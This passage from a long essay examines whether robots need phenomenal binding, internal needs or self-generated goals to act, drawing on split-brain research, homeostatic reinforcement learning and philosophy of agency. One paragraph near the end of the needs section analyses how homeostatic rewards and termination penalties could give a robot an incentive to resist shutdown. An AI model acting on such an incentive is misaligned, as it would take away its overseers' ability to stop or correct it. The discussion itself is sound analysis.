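Robots running on classical chips have cleaned kitchens in homes that were new to them, so it is hard to call them lame. The robots that fetched ketchup when somebody asked for milk aren't evidence for Pearce either, since most of them found the bottle, gripped it and put it in the basket. Their error was that something other than the request determined which object they went for.

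These successes don't cleanly test feature binding, because a robot may be able to grip a plate by its edge without representing the plate's other features. A better test would be to put four objects on a table (a red cup, a blue cup, a red bowl and a blue bowl), shuffle them between trials and ask the robot for the red cup. A robot that used only colour or only shape would be right half the time. To be right nearly every time, it would have to combine the two.

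Suppose a robot passed this test and also did housework well. Pearce argues that classical computers can't bind phenomenally and that effective action needs phenomenal binding. The robot's success would show that these claims can't both be true, but not which is false. One could conclude that the robot has unified experience, though its success gives no particular reason to think so. The more modest conclusion is that feature binding is enough for the task. Pearce's statements in 2026 amount to much the same view, since he keeps the claim about computers but makes no firm claim about which tasks they can't do.

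Pearce could also defend the 2010 prediction by saying that housework doesn't require binding. But if a task stops counting as soon as a robot succeeds at it, no robot could ever prove the prediction wrong. To make it testable, he would have to name in advance the tasks that require binding.

### People who see one object at a time

Pearce and his allies also appeal to brain damage. Qualia Computing argues that phenomenal binding must be useful because people process information worse when it breaks down. It gives the example of *simultanagnosia*, in which a person can't see more than one object at once.

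Somebody who sees a cup but not the bowl beside it may well knock the bowl over while reaching for the cup. The person may have lost the joined information, so that no part of the brain that guides the hand has both positions at once, or the joined experience, or both. The accident alone doesn't show which. An engineer could produce the same accident in a robot by limiting its vision program to one object at a time. The robot would hit the bowl as it reached for the cup, and the missing position would fully explain the accident without any reference to what the robot had experienced.

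A more informative case would be a patient who reported seeing only the cup but regularly steered their hand around the bowl. Information about both objects would then be guiding the hand, even though the patient could not report seeing them together. If patients always hit the bowl, we still could not tell the two kinds of loss apart.

Pearce's chess example supports the explanation by information. He says that phenomenal binding lets most people outperform someone with simultanagnosia, but that Stockfish, a chess program he thinks has no conscious experience, outperforms everybody. A player who sees only one piece at a time will miss that a bishop is attacking a rook. Stockfish detects the attack because it stores the positions of all the pieces together and computes which pieces attack which.

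### What split-brain patients can and can't do

Some people with severe epilepsy have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech. These patients show how well a person can act when the brain combines less of its information.

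*Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes the classic experiments. The patient looks at a point between two screens, which also hide the patient's hands. Researchers flash an image on one screen for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for the patient to look over at it. If the image is on the left, the patient typically says nothing was there, yet the left hand can pick out the matching object. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues recount in *Split-Brain* (2020) that a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but couldn't say why he had drawn it.

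In another test Joe, whom research papers call J.W., saw the word "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. He seemed to have combined the two words. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) argues that this was an illusion, because when the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Both words had influenced the hand, but their meanings were combined only in the drawing.

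The division was never complete, however. Three of the four patients Johnson (1980) tested could say aloud whether a stimulus belonged to a category such as "odd" or "even" wherever it appeared. De Haan and colleagues report that most patients can't compare the shapes of two objects on opposite sides but can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. Patients also say they feel unchanged after the operation, and they behave normally in company.

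In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the classic picture with a long series of tests on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients couldn't compare stimuli across the two sides of their visual field, as earlier studies had found. But they could tell when a stimulus appeared anywhere in view, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

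In their reply, Volz and colleagues proposed that one half of the brain had learned to signal the other through the body, for example by tiny movements of the eyes or face. They call this *cross-cueing*. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 that researchers flashed on his left, but larger numbers took him steadily longer. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues add that nerve connections the surgeons had left intact could carry rough information about location, and that either half of the brain can control either hand in simple pointing.

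They also say that Pinto's patient could report where a stimulus was but not what it was when the answer had to come from the other half of the brain. That is hard to reconcile with Pinto and colleagues' own summary, which lists identity among the things the patient could report, so the two groups disagree partly about the findings themselves. Reaction times could have helped settle this. Pinto and colleagues found no significant difference between the hands in reaction times for pointing to locations, which counts against slow signalling, but they didn't report times for spoken answers, where cross-cueing is most likely.

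In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four new patients. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot using the same hand, or the matching spot on the other hand. The patients gave the following numbers of correct responses.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand | Chance |
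|---|---|---|---|---|
| T.J. | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 25% |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 25% |
| L.J. | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20% |

T.J.'s 26 correct answers show that she could feel with her left hand, but when Bekir and colleagues put an object in that hand and asked her to name it, she said she felt nothing. B.T. showed no sign of division in any task, although his surviving fibres were from a part of the corpus callosum that researchers associate with vision. He had also had about six years to adapt. A small connection can evidently be enough to prevent division if it carries the right information.

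Bekir and colleagues say their results do not support the unified control that Pinto and colleagues reported. T.J.'s results on touch are strong evidence, but other comparisons rest on very few trials, partly because the experimenters stopped when patients became frustrated. N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because guessing would produce at least that score 5.8% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The three fully divided patients were also tested only 6 to 34 months after surgery, so they had less time to learn cross-cueing than patients tested many years afterward.

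### Coordination through the body and the surroundings

Split-brain patients fail in the laboratory when researchers block the usual ways for information to get from one half of the brain to the other. They hide the patient's hands, use a blindfold or flash an image too briefly for the eyes to move. In a kitchen, a patient who hears a noise turns her head, and both halves of her brain see the same kettle. If one half starts her walking, the other half moves too and can sense the movement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) mentions that the halves share one body, one face and one voice. Brooks's robot Herbert coordinated its wheels and arm in much the same way, and an octopus's arm can extend even without signals from the brain.

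Dividing the work sometimes even helps. Volz and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which split-brain patients searched a display for a target. The patients found it about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides as when it was all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the display was spread out. This would make sense if each half of a patient's brain searched its own part of the display.

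A task therefore needs joined information only if one of its decisions depends on several pieces of information together. A robot can stop at a wall using one distance sensor. Two arms carrying a tray can keep it level by each holding their own end at a fixed height, even if their controllers share no information. But a robot that has to choose a red cup from among red bowls and blue cups must combine colour with shape somewhere. T.J. needed the position of a touch on one hand to guide the other, and since she was blindfolded, neither her body nor the room supplied it. Comparing two hidden objects also requires joined information. In all these cases, the presence or absence of feature binding, or some similar joining of information, is enough to explain success or failure.

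None of this settles what the patients experience. Schechter and Bayne explain in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021) that Pinto and colleagues infer from accurate responses that a patient is still one agent, and from this that the patient still has one consciousness. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence can't decide the question. The patient might be two agents that coordinate their actions, or one agent with poorly joined experiences, like somebody watching a film with the sound out of sync. Volz and colleagues think the right half has a separate stream of consciousness because it can match pictures to words and remember them without the speaking half knowing, though a program can also do matching and memory tasks.

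Qualia Computing suggests replacing the corpus callosum with artificial neurons that do the same job, to see whether unity survives. If the artificial neurons passed on the same signals, the half of the brain that controls speech would presumably say the same things, so asking the subject wouldn't show whether unity had survived.

De Haan and colleagues propose a more practical experiment. A patient would choose freely among four options by imagining a different activity for each, and a scanner would read the choice from each half of the brain separately. Two independent choosers with no preferences would agree in about a quarter of the trials. If the halves agreed no more often than that, it would be hard to argue that the patient makes a single decision. If they nearly always agreed, they might be one agent, or two agents with the same habits or a hidden way of signalling. Even the clearest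 result about how the patient decides would not settle what the patient experiences, since two robots choosing at random would also agree a quarter of the time.

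## Whether acting requires needs or values inside the robot

A robot that can link colour to shape can fetch the red cup from a crowded table, even if it has no internal mechanism that ranks fetching the cup above dropping it. Some researchers think such a robot will manage only while people look after it, and that a robot left alone in a changing world needs something of its own to protect. They usually speak of needs or values, but those terms cover several mechanisms that affect behaviour differently.

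An *essential variable*, a term from the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, is a quantity that a system must keep within limits to survive, such as an animal's body temperature or a robot's battery charge. A *reward* is a number that a learning program receives after acting, and the program adjusts itself to get more reward. A *self-generated goal* is an outcome that the robot chooses for itself.

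If a robot's battery charge is an essential variable, a fall below the limit immediately changes what the robot does. If charging earns a reward, the robot becomes more likely to return to its charging dock in similar circumstances later. A robot that generates goals might practise docking in the dark, even when its battery is full and nobody has asked it to.

### Staying within limits

Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that Ashby saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, not reaching a single target state. To demonstrate this, Ashby built the homeostat, an electromagnetic device made of four units that he could connect in different ways. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes its two feedback loops. One is ordinary feedback between the units and their surroundings. The other monitors the essential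 variables. When one of them leaves its limits, the homeostat changes its connections at random until it finds some that hold the variables steady. Ashby called this *ultrastability*.

The additional loop can help the light-following robot recover when an engineer swaps the wires to its motor. With the wires swapped, a robot with *k* = 0.5 turns away from the lamp, and its error grows from 40 degrees to 60, 90 and 135. Suppose the loop draws a new *k* at random between −4 and 4 whenever the error is above 100 degrees. Any *k* between −2 and 0 will bring the robot back to the lamp. That is a quarter of the range, so the robot needs about four draws on average. It recovers without representing the wires, and without anyone having prepared it for this fault.

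Random search soon becomes too slow, however, as the number of connections grows. If ten connections each had to land in the right quarter of their range at the same time, a robot would need about a million draws, and one that walks would probably fall before it found the right combination.

### Robots that recovered from swapped vision

Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2000 paper *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that move towards lights. Each robot had a neural network whose cells had a normal range of activity. When a cell's activity left this range, its connections became able to change.

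Di Paolo produced the networks by simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly keeps the best-scoring robots and makes altered copies of them. Robots scored well if they approached one light after another over a long period and their cells stayed within range. They evolved only with normal vision (Di Paolo, 2006, lecture slides). Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, in a minimal version of a psychological experiment in which a person adapted to altered vision.

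When Di Paolo swapped the robots' sensors, they stopped finding the lights. In most cases their cells went out of range, which set off changes in the connections. After a long period of moving the wrong way, the robots began to find the lights again with their sensors still swapped. They also eventually recovered when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors.

Since the robots had never encountered swapped sensors, evolution can't have given them a special rule for that fault. But the quantity they kept within limits was the activity of their own cells. They didn't need light, and missing it did them no harm. Robots that found lights also had stable cell activity only because evolution had favoured networks that achieved both. A network could presumably have become stable again while its robot circled in the dark. And where the swap left cell activity within limits,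 nothing would have triggered a repair. Di Paolo called the results preliminary and listed unsolved questions. The results are good evidence that an internal standard can help a robot recover, but that standard doesn't have to concern anything the robot needs from its surroundings.

### Turning a need into a reward

Ashby's machine searches at random, whereas animals learn which actions relieve which needs. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) wanted to combine feedback theories of hunger with theories of *reinforcement learning*, which is learning from reward by trial and error. Feedback theories could explain a simple response such as going to eat, but not how an animal learns a complicated way of finding food. Reinforcement learning theories could explain that learning, but not what makes something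 rewarding.

Their solution was to calculate the reward from the need. The *drive* is the distance between the present internal state *h* and a set-point *h\**, and the reward is the fall in drive. In a simple version with one need and squared distance,

D(h) = (h* − h)²

reward = D(before) − D(after)

For a battery with a set-point of 10, equal amounts of charge earn very different rewards.

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
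|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose that delivering a parcel earns 8 points and takes as long as adding two units of charge. Ignoring the charge used on the trip, a robot that looks one step ahead will charge when it has 6 units of charge and deliver when it has 8. An engineer doesn't have to set the switching point. If charging instead earned a flat 2 points per unit, it would be worth the same whether the battery was almost empty or almost full.

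For several needs, Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The squared distance is the case where *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, and it treats each need separately. Keramati and Gutkin prefer *n* > *m* > 1, which makes a strong need reduce the value of relieving another, as they think happens in animals. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a robot whose only problem is its battery still gets a reward of 12 for charging from 6 to 8. If its temperature is also 4 units from its set-point, the reward for the same charging is only about 6.

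Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent collecting these rewards will keep itself close to its set-points, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let each step's delay multiply a reward by γ, a number below 1. Adding up the rewards and grouping the terms gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering its later deviations. If γ were 1, a robot that let its charge fall from 10 to 2 and then restored it would lose 64 and gain 64, ending up level with one that had stayed at 10. With γ at 0.9, it gets back only 57.6, so letting the battery run down leaves it 6.4 worse off.

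An agent of this kind can also learn to act before it has a need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same. A robot trained this way could charge before a long trip, which partly answers Kirsh's complaint about robots that serve only their strongest current need.

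The reward depends on how accurately the robot measures its own state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which discusses robots as an application, points out that organisms have to estimate their internal states accurately enough. If a robot's battery gauge jumped to 10 as soon as it touched the dock, the robot would get no further reward for staying and would leave with an empty battery.

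### What is left of a reward after training

Engineers now use rewards of this general kind for robot bodies. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose motors can overheat. The researchers trained it in simulation, with 8,192 copies walking on flat ground. Each copy's score was the sum of many rewards and penalties. Moving at the commanded speed added up to 1.0 and turning at the commanded rate added up to 0.8, while jerky movement subtracted a little and termination of a run subtracted 200. Another term, with a weight of 2.0, covered motor temperature, with a limit of 60°C. It allowed a cool motor to warm quickly but penalised a motor near the limit for warming more than slightly.

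Suppose one motor is warming by 0.4 degrees a second more than the formula allows. The penalty is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 of the full speed reward of 1. If the robot walks half a metre per second too slowly, the speed reward falls to 0.37, so slowing down earns a higher total if it stops the extra warming. In training, the robot's "need" for cool motors is a number that the other terms can outweigh.

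A later project, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), trained policies in two stages using a model of heat throughout the robot's body. In tests of the method, a real Unitree A1 robot walked steadily for long periods over varied ground.

After training, engineers normally copy only the policy to the robot, not the reward formula, so raising the formula's temperature limit to 80°C afterward wouldn't change how the robot walks. If the policy's inputs include the motor temperatures, a hot motor can still change the robot's walk. Otherwise, the robot just walks in a way that kept its motors cool in training. An experimenter could test which is the case by sending the policy a false temperature reading. A robot that ignored it would be acting from habit, like the overtrained rats.

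Even a policy that reads the motor temperatures may be unable to detect that its response has stopped working. If a leg bent and the gait that usually keeps the motors cooler began to heat them more, a policy with fixed connections could keep using that gait until the motors failed. In Di Paolo's robots, by contrast, the standard still applied while they acted and could change their connections. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes something similar for artificial agents, in which estimates of the internal state serve as a reward and also control how the policy adapts.

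### Robots that choose what to practise

A robot can also have a reward unrelated to its body. In *intrinsically motivated* learning, the reward comes from novelty, surprise or improvement, and the robot uses it to choose its own practice goals.

| Practice goal | Success last week | Success this week | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
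| Fold a shirt | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A robot rewarded for improvement practises with a drawer until it stops getting better, then moves on. By then it may be able to make some progress with a shirt. A robot rewarded for success would instead keep picking up blocks, which it can already do, and one that sought out failure would struggle with the shirt indefinitely.

While the robot practises, it can represent "drawer open" as a goal that no person chose, but it didn't choose to value improvement. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot as having the assigned "meta-task of learning as much as possible". The paper ranks it as the most autonomous, above robots that set only their own subgoals and robots that only find a way to do a given task. It cites studies of goal discovery by Fallas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) and Romero and colleagues (2025),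 but considers this much autonomy remote from the practical demands of robotics, where people mostly build machines for a particular purpose. Such autonomy could still be useful when a task is vague or the surroundings keep changing.

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) sets a higher standard. A system with *weak autonomy* chooses how to reach goals that others give it. A system with *strong autonomy* sets its own goals and values, and can rebuild the function it uses to evaluate actions. The robot with the drawer falls between the two, because it sets goals but can't revise what makes a goal worth choosing. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no machine with strong autonomy.

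An agent can choose goals in this way without inventing them. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) presents a formal model that distinguishes goals, which describe states to bring about, from *motivations*, which give reasons for adopting goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that could lead an agent to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. The model's autonomous agent has motivations of varying strength and a stock of known goals, from which it adopts the set that would best satisfy its motivations. If its hunger grows, it may choose a different goal from the same stock, even though its surroundings haven't changed.

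Under their definitions, a robot that rivets panels to a hull is an agent even if it has no motivations. This is weak support for the view that acting doesn't require needs, because they define an agent as an object that serves somebody's goal, so even a table counts while it holds up a computer. The riveting robot is a better argument for that view than the definition, since it senses and moves things whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

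### Whether a robot must have something at stake

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that have vulnerable bodies and must regulate them to keep working. They argued that such a machine would have something at stake in what it does, and that regulating its body could give it motivation and an equivalent of feeling.

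*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability as a circular process in which a poor internal state makes it harder for an agent to improve that state. For example, if a robot's camera dims as its battery drains, the robot may be unable to see its charging dock when it most needs to charge. A small shortage of charge then matters more than it would if the robot could always recharge later.

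Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make a longer argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). A physical agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and even the policy that controls it. Some states, like a dead battery far from any help, leave it unable to act. To avoid all such states for a long time, they argue, an agent should keep open as many future options as it can control, which they call *empowerment*. This requires a good causal model of the world, which should also help in unfamiliar situations. Since other agents affect the options available, an agent can also benefit from keeping them in good condition, and the researchers think care for others could develop from this.

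They report no experiment of their own but cite several by other researchers. In one, agents that used their internal states to switch between policies did better than standard ones, especially in complex environments. In another line of work, agents get no reward for survival and only try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible, which requires staying alive. These agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored more freely at other times.

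In a simplified case, an agent scores log 4, or about 1.39, for every step on which it chooses freely among four moves. Its food is five steps away, and it has energy for five steps. If it wanders, it scores about 6.9 in total and then dies. If it walks straight to the food, it scores nothing for five steps, but then it scores 1.39 a step again and soon passes the wanderer's total. An agent can therefore maintain its energy without a set-point for energy, although it still needs some way to rank outcomes as better or worse.

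The evidence on care fits the argument less well. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling* receive information about their surroundings and their own internal states, and in one condition about their partner's internal state. Christov-Moore and colleagues summarise a study of this type in which both agents had to regulate themselves to survive. Agents that could observe a partner's state didn't help unless the partner's deviation was part of their own drive.

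This follows from the squared formula. Suppose an agent at 9 can give one unit of energy to a partner at 4. Giving raises the agent's own drive from 1 to 4, which lowers its reward by 3, and reduces the partner's drive from 36 to 25. If the agent's reward includes both drives, giving raises it by 8. In that study, then, the helping came from a term that the researchers had added to the drive, since vulnerability and knowledge of the partner weren't enough to produce it. Care might still develop without such a term among agents that depend on one another for longer, as Christov-Moore and colleagues expect, but the study doesn't provide evidence of this.

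The behaviour also does not depend on a body at risk. The Lego robot that "ate" on dark tiles had an energy store that existed only as a number in its program. The temperature term shaped the policies of the 8,192 simulated quadrupeds, although no real motor got hot while they were learning. Even the circular process can run in a simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest making a simulated agent's sensors less precise as its energy falls, or weakening its motors with use. The equations would be the same as for a physical robot, and so would the agent's choices if it received the same inputs.

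Conversely, a vulnerable body alone does not affect how a robot controls its actions. The bearings of a factory arm wear out, and eventually the arm will seize up. If no sensor detects the wear and no part of the program responds to it, the arm will work the same way until then.

A physical body brings some risks that a simulation leaves out. A robot learning in a real building can break in ways its designers didn't think to simulate, and one bad fall may end its learning, whereas designers can restart a simulated agent that has died. These risks are good reasons to test self-maintaining robots physically, but they don't show whether such a robot would feel anything, which Man and Damasio's proposal also concerns.

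Heylighen traces all values to organisms that must constantly maintain themselves, and describes tastes and similar sensations as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The quadruped's 60°C limit similarly protects its motors, but engineers chose it. Heylighen says that non-living systems do not act to counteract disturbances. This is true of his examples, billiard balls and rivers, but a light-following robot turns back when somebody pushes it off course. That does not settle whether self-maintenance would make such a goal the robot's own.

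A robot with needs might also resist being switched off, because it acts to preserve itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they think that powerful machines with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. The risk depends on how engineers write the reward. Suppose a robot uses the homeostatic formula and receives no more rewards or penalties once it is off. At its set-point, its expected total reward can't be above zero, so it loses nothing by being off. If its battery is low and can only get lower, being off is better. But a robot on its way to the dock would lose the reward it was about to earn. Rewarding a robot for regulating a variable therefore doesn't always reward it for avoiding shutdown, though a large penalty when a run ends, like the 200 points in the quadruped's training, could push it much further towards doing so.

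### What a robot can do without needs

Acting in the world, even skilfully, doesn't require needs or any other internal value. Factory robots weld and rivet all day with no variable they must protect and no reward while they work. The trained policies that cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes learned by imitating recorded movements, and no hunger or curiosity made them pick up the plates.

Needs are more useful when a robot has to manage by itself for a long time. They can change its priorities as its condition changes, so that charging is urgent when the battery is low and optional when it is not. An engineer could instead send the robot to its dock at two o'clock every night, but that schedule would fail if cold weather drained the battery by noon.

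A need can also make a robot persist. If a trolley blocks the dock, the robot keeps losing charge, so it has a continuing reason to try another route or another dock. But feedback from an unfinished task is enough to make a robot persist, whether or not it needs anything. An ordinary delivery robot with a stored address can keep trying in the same way, because there is still some distance to the address until it arrives.

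An internal standard seems hardest to replace when a robot must recover from unfamiliar damage. The robot must have some sign that things are going wrong, and that sign must be able to change how it acts. Di Paolo's robots used the activity of their cells, and the light follower with the swapped wires used its heading error, so the standard doesn't have to concern survival, but it does have to register the damage. A quadruped that monitored only its motor temperatures could keep walking on a cracked leg until the leg broke, as long as the motors stayed cool.

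## Whether a robot's goals can be its own

The engineers who trained the four-legged robot to keep its motors cool could have trained it to burn them out instead, so whether staying cool is the robot's own goal is doubtful. Sceptics regard talk of a machine's goals as a figure of speech. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares it to saying that detergent cleans stains. Others think a robot could have goals of its own, but they disagree about what would make a goal the robot's own.

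Wong distinguishes two approaches to such questions. A field biologist who meets an unknown species has only its behaviour to go on, while a physiologist asks what internal structure makes action possible.

### Goals as good predictions

Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has goals and beliefs and will act sensibly on them. In his view, a system has a goal if this method predicts its behavior reliably, so no further fact about its internal workings or history separates real goals from simulated ones.

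In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung's test for the lowest grade of goal-directedness is whether assuming that a system has a goal helps to predict its behaviour. A chess program passes, because an opponent can predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator fails. Although it is perfectly reliable, assuming that it wants to get its sums right doesn't improve predictions, since there is no state that it keeps seeking out. Dung adds that such patterns in behaviour exist whether or not an observer notices them.

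The best argument for Dennett's view is that people also infer each other's goals from behaviour. Someone who sees a neighbour running for the bus concludes that she wants to catch it, without examining her brain. If her behaviour is good enough evidence of a goal, a critic needs a reason to reject the same evidence from a robot.

The main objection is that we can predict a machine's behaviour by assuming a goal without knowing whose goal it is. Suppose a child steers a toy car by remote control towards a sandpit. An observer can predict the car's path by assuming that it is trying to get there, but the goal is the child's. A defender of Dennett can reply that this prediction fails if the observer keeps watching, because the car stops when the child puts down the controller. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger even when its owner is asleep. Prediction can therefore distinguish a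 goal that somebody supplies from moment to moment from one that the robot itself carries.

Dennett's test doesn't show whether a robot has a goal only because a factory installed it, and on his view this doesn't matter. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, instead read Dennett as saying that an agent pursues "self-defined objectives", and they conclude that the goals of present machines are more apparent than real. But the test as Dung describes it doesn't require self-defined objectives, and the chess program passes it without having defined its own.

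### Purposes lent by the designer

On the designer view, a robot's purposes belong to its makers, much as words on a page have meaning only because people use them. Searle argued similarly about meaning in his answer to the robot reply. If the design fixes what a robot is for and what it does, the robot's actions only extend its makers' agency, even when those actions surprise them. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out this argument but argues against its strict form.

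Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, bases the view on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. Aristotle observed that an oak grows and reproduces through a principle within itself, whereas nothing in a wooden bed makes it a bed or repairs it when it breaks. The bed can burn, but it does so because it is wood. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment.

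Fourie's account can also explain why a machine may seem to look after itself. Once somebody imposes a goal on a machine, it must also do whatever reaching that goal requires. A vacuum robot cleaning a large flat must recharge partway through, so it returns to the charger because its owner wants clean floors. This is the best argument for the designer view, because it explains self-preserving behaviour without assuming that the robot has any purpose of its own.

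The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines can't act at all because they lack a first-person perspective. As Berkich reconstructs her argument, an agent must be able to form intentions, and forming an intention means thinking approvingly "I shall do this". That requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of other information can supply. For example, Oedipus can demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer.

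Berkich replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which an action is intentional when it is caused in the right way by a favourable attitude to some result and a belief that the action will bring it about. Baker herself later accepted that a dog reasons from a simpler first-person perspective when it digs where it buried a bone.

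Berkich also thinks that sceptics have too narrow an idea of programming. They picture something like a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. By contrast, mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity a destination, and each rover mapped the ground and chose a route by comparing slopes and obstacles. Its programmers didn't have the information it used to choose.

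A defender of the designer view can accept all of this. People on Earth picked the destination, the route was a means to it, and the rover had no way of preferring a different crater. The rovers are good evidence that a design needn't settle everything a robot does, but they don't show that a robot's goals are its own. Berkich claims only that the rovers formed intentions "of the crudest sort", and he accepts that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have attitudes like the ones in Davidson's account. Still, a robot can act even if its goals come from people. Wong makes a similar point: even if artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, artificial agents can still act, and we still need to explain what their acting consists in.

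### Goals that keep a system going

Barandiaran and Rama base goals on how a system maintains itself. A heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs rely on it to keep going, and it relies on them. Whether it pumps well or badly therefore depends on the body as it is now, not on a designer or evolution.

They think behaviour is organised in a similar way. Habits grow stronger with use, and over time an animal develops a web of habits that support one another. Its goals are nested within this web. A guest at a party may look in a cupboard to find a glass, want the glass for a ginger ale, and want the ginger ale partly to feel at ease. An action goes wrong when it doesn't support the other actions and goals that depend on it. The standard for failure therefore comes from the agent, which is the main attraction of the organism view.

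Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a tension between an agent's present state and another state. The tension guides behaviour and disappears when the agent reaches the goal. This also avoids a problem with defining a goal as whatever state a system ends up in, since on that definition nothing could ever miss its goal, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. The other state doesn't have to be reachable. For example, a migrating bird will still head for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. Their definition therefore explains missed targets better than the cyberneticists' account of a torpedo in an empty sea.

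On one account, genuinely goal-directed behaviour has three requirements: initiation, modulatory execution and termination. A vacuum robot that returns to its charger is a useful test case.

*Initiation* means that the behaviour must begin in a way that depends on the goal. A man who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk didn't set out to find it, but he does bend down to pick it up. A vacuum robot that stops cleaning and heads for its charger because its battery has fallen to 15% seems to meet this requirement, while one that bumps into the charger while cleaning doesn't.

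*Modulatory execution* means the system can correct for disturbances on the way and switch to another method when something blocks the first. If a rug turns the robot aside, it can steer back using the charger's infrared signal. A robot with a map of the flat meets the condition because it can also try another way round if somebody closes a door, while a cheaper model might keep bumping into the door.

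*Termination* concerns what the system does after it succeeds or fails. Success has to lead to something else the system is pursuing. After a failure, the system has to adjust its method, try a different one, or give up in a way that alters its other goals. Endless blind repetition doesn't count, and neither does recording the failure and halting. A robot that recharges and then returns to a half-cleaned room handles success well. But if it can't find the charger, it may just stop and beep, and Barandiaran and Rama would say it is indifferent to having failed.

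An engineer could improve this robot so that, after two failed returns, it sets out earlier the next day, cleans the nearest rooms first and avoids the corridor where it got lost. Its behaviour would then meet all three requirements. Barandiaran and Rama could still deny that the goal was its own, because they present the requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and ground them in self-maintenance. The robot's docking routine persists whether or not the robot docks successfully. If the robot can't get back to its charger, the routine stays in its memory unchanged until a person carries the robot there. An animal's habits, by contrast, can weaken with disuse, and they end if the animal starves.

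Unlike an animal's routines, the vacuum robot's don't sustain one another. This difference lies in how the two work now, so a machine whose routines did sustain one another would presumably have goals of its own, regardless of its origin. Homeostatic robots, whose connections change when their internal activity goes out of range, are a small step in that direction.

The requirement about failure also helps in judging the robots that fetched ketchup when somebody asked for milk. Infants of 8 to 12 months make a similar mistake. After finding a toy several times in one place, they often search there again, even when they have just watched an adult hide it somewhere else. But just after a failed search, infants look more at the people around them, and psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then try the other place. A robot policy trained only to copy recorded movements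 has no obvious way to detect that the wrong bottle is in the basket.

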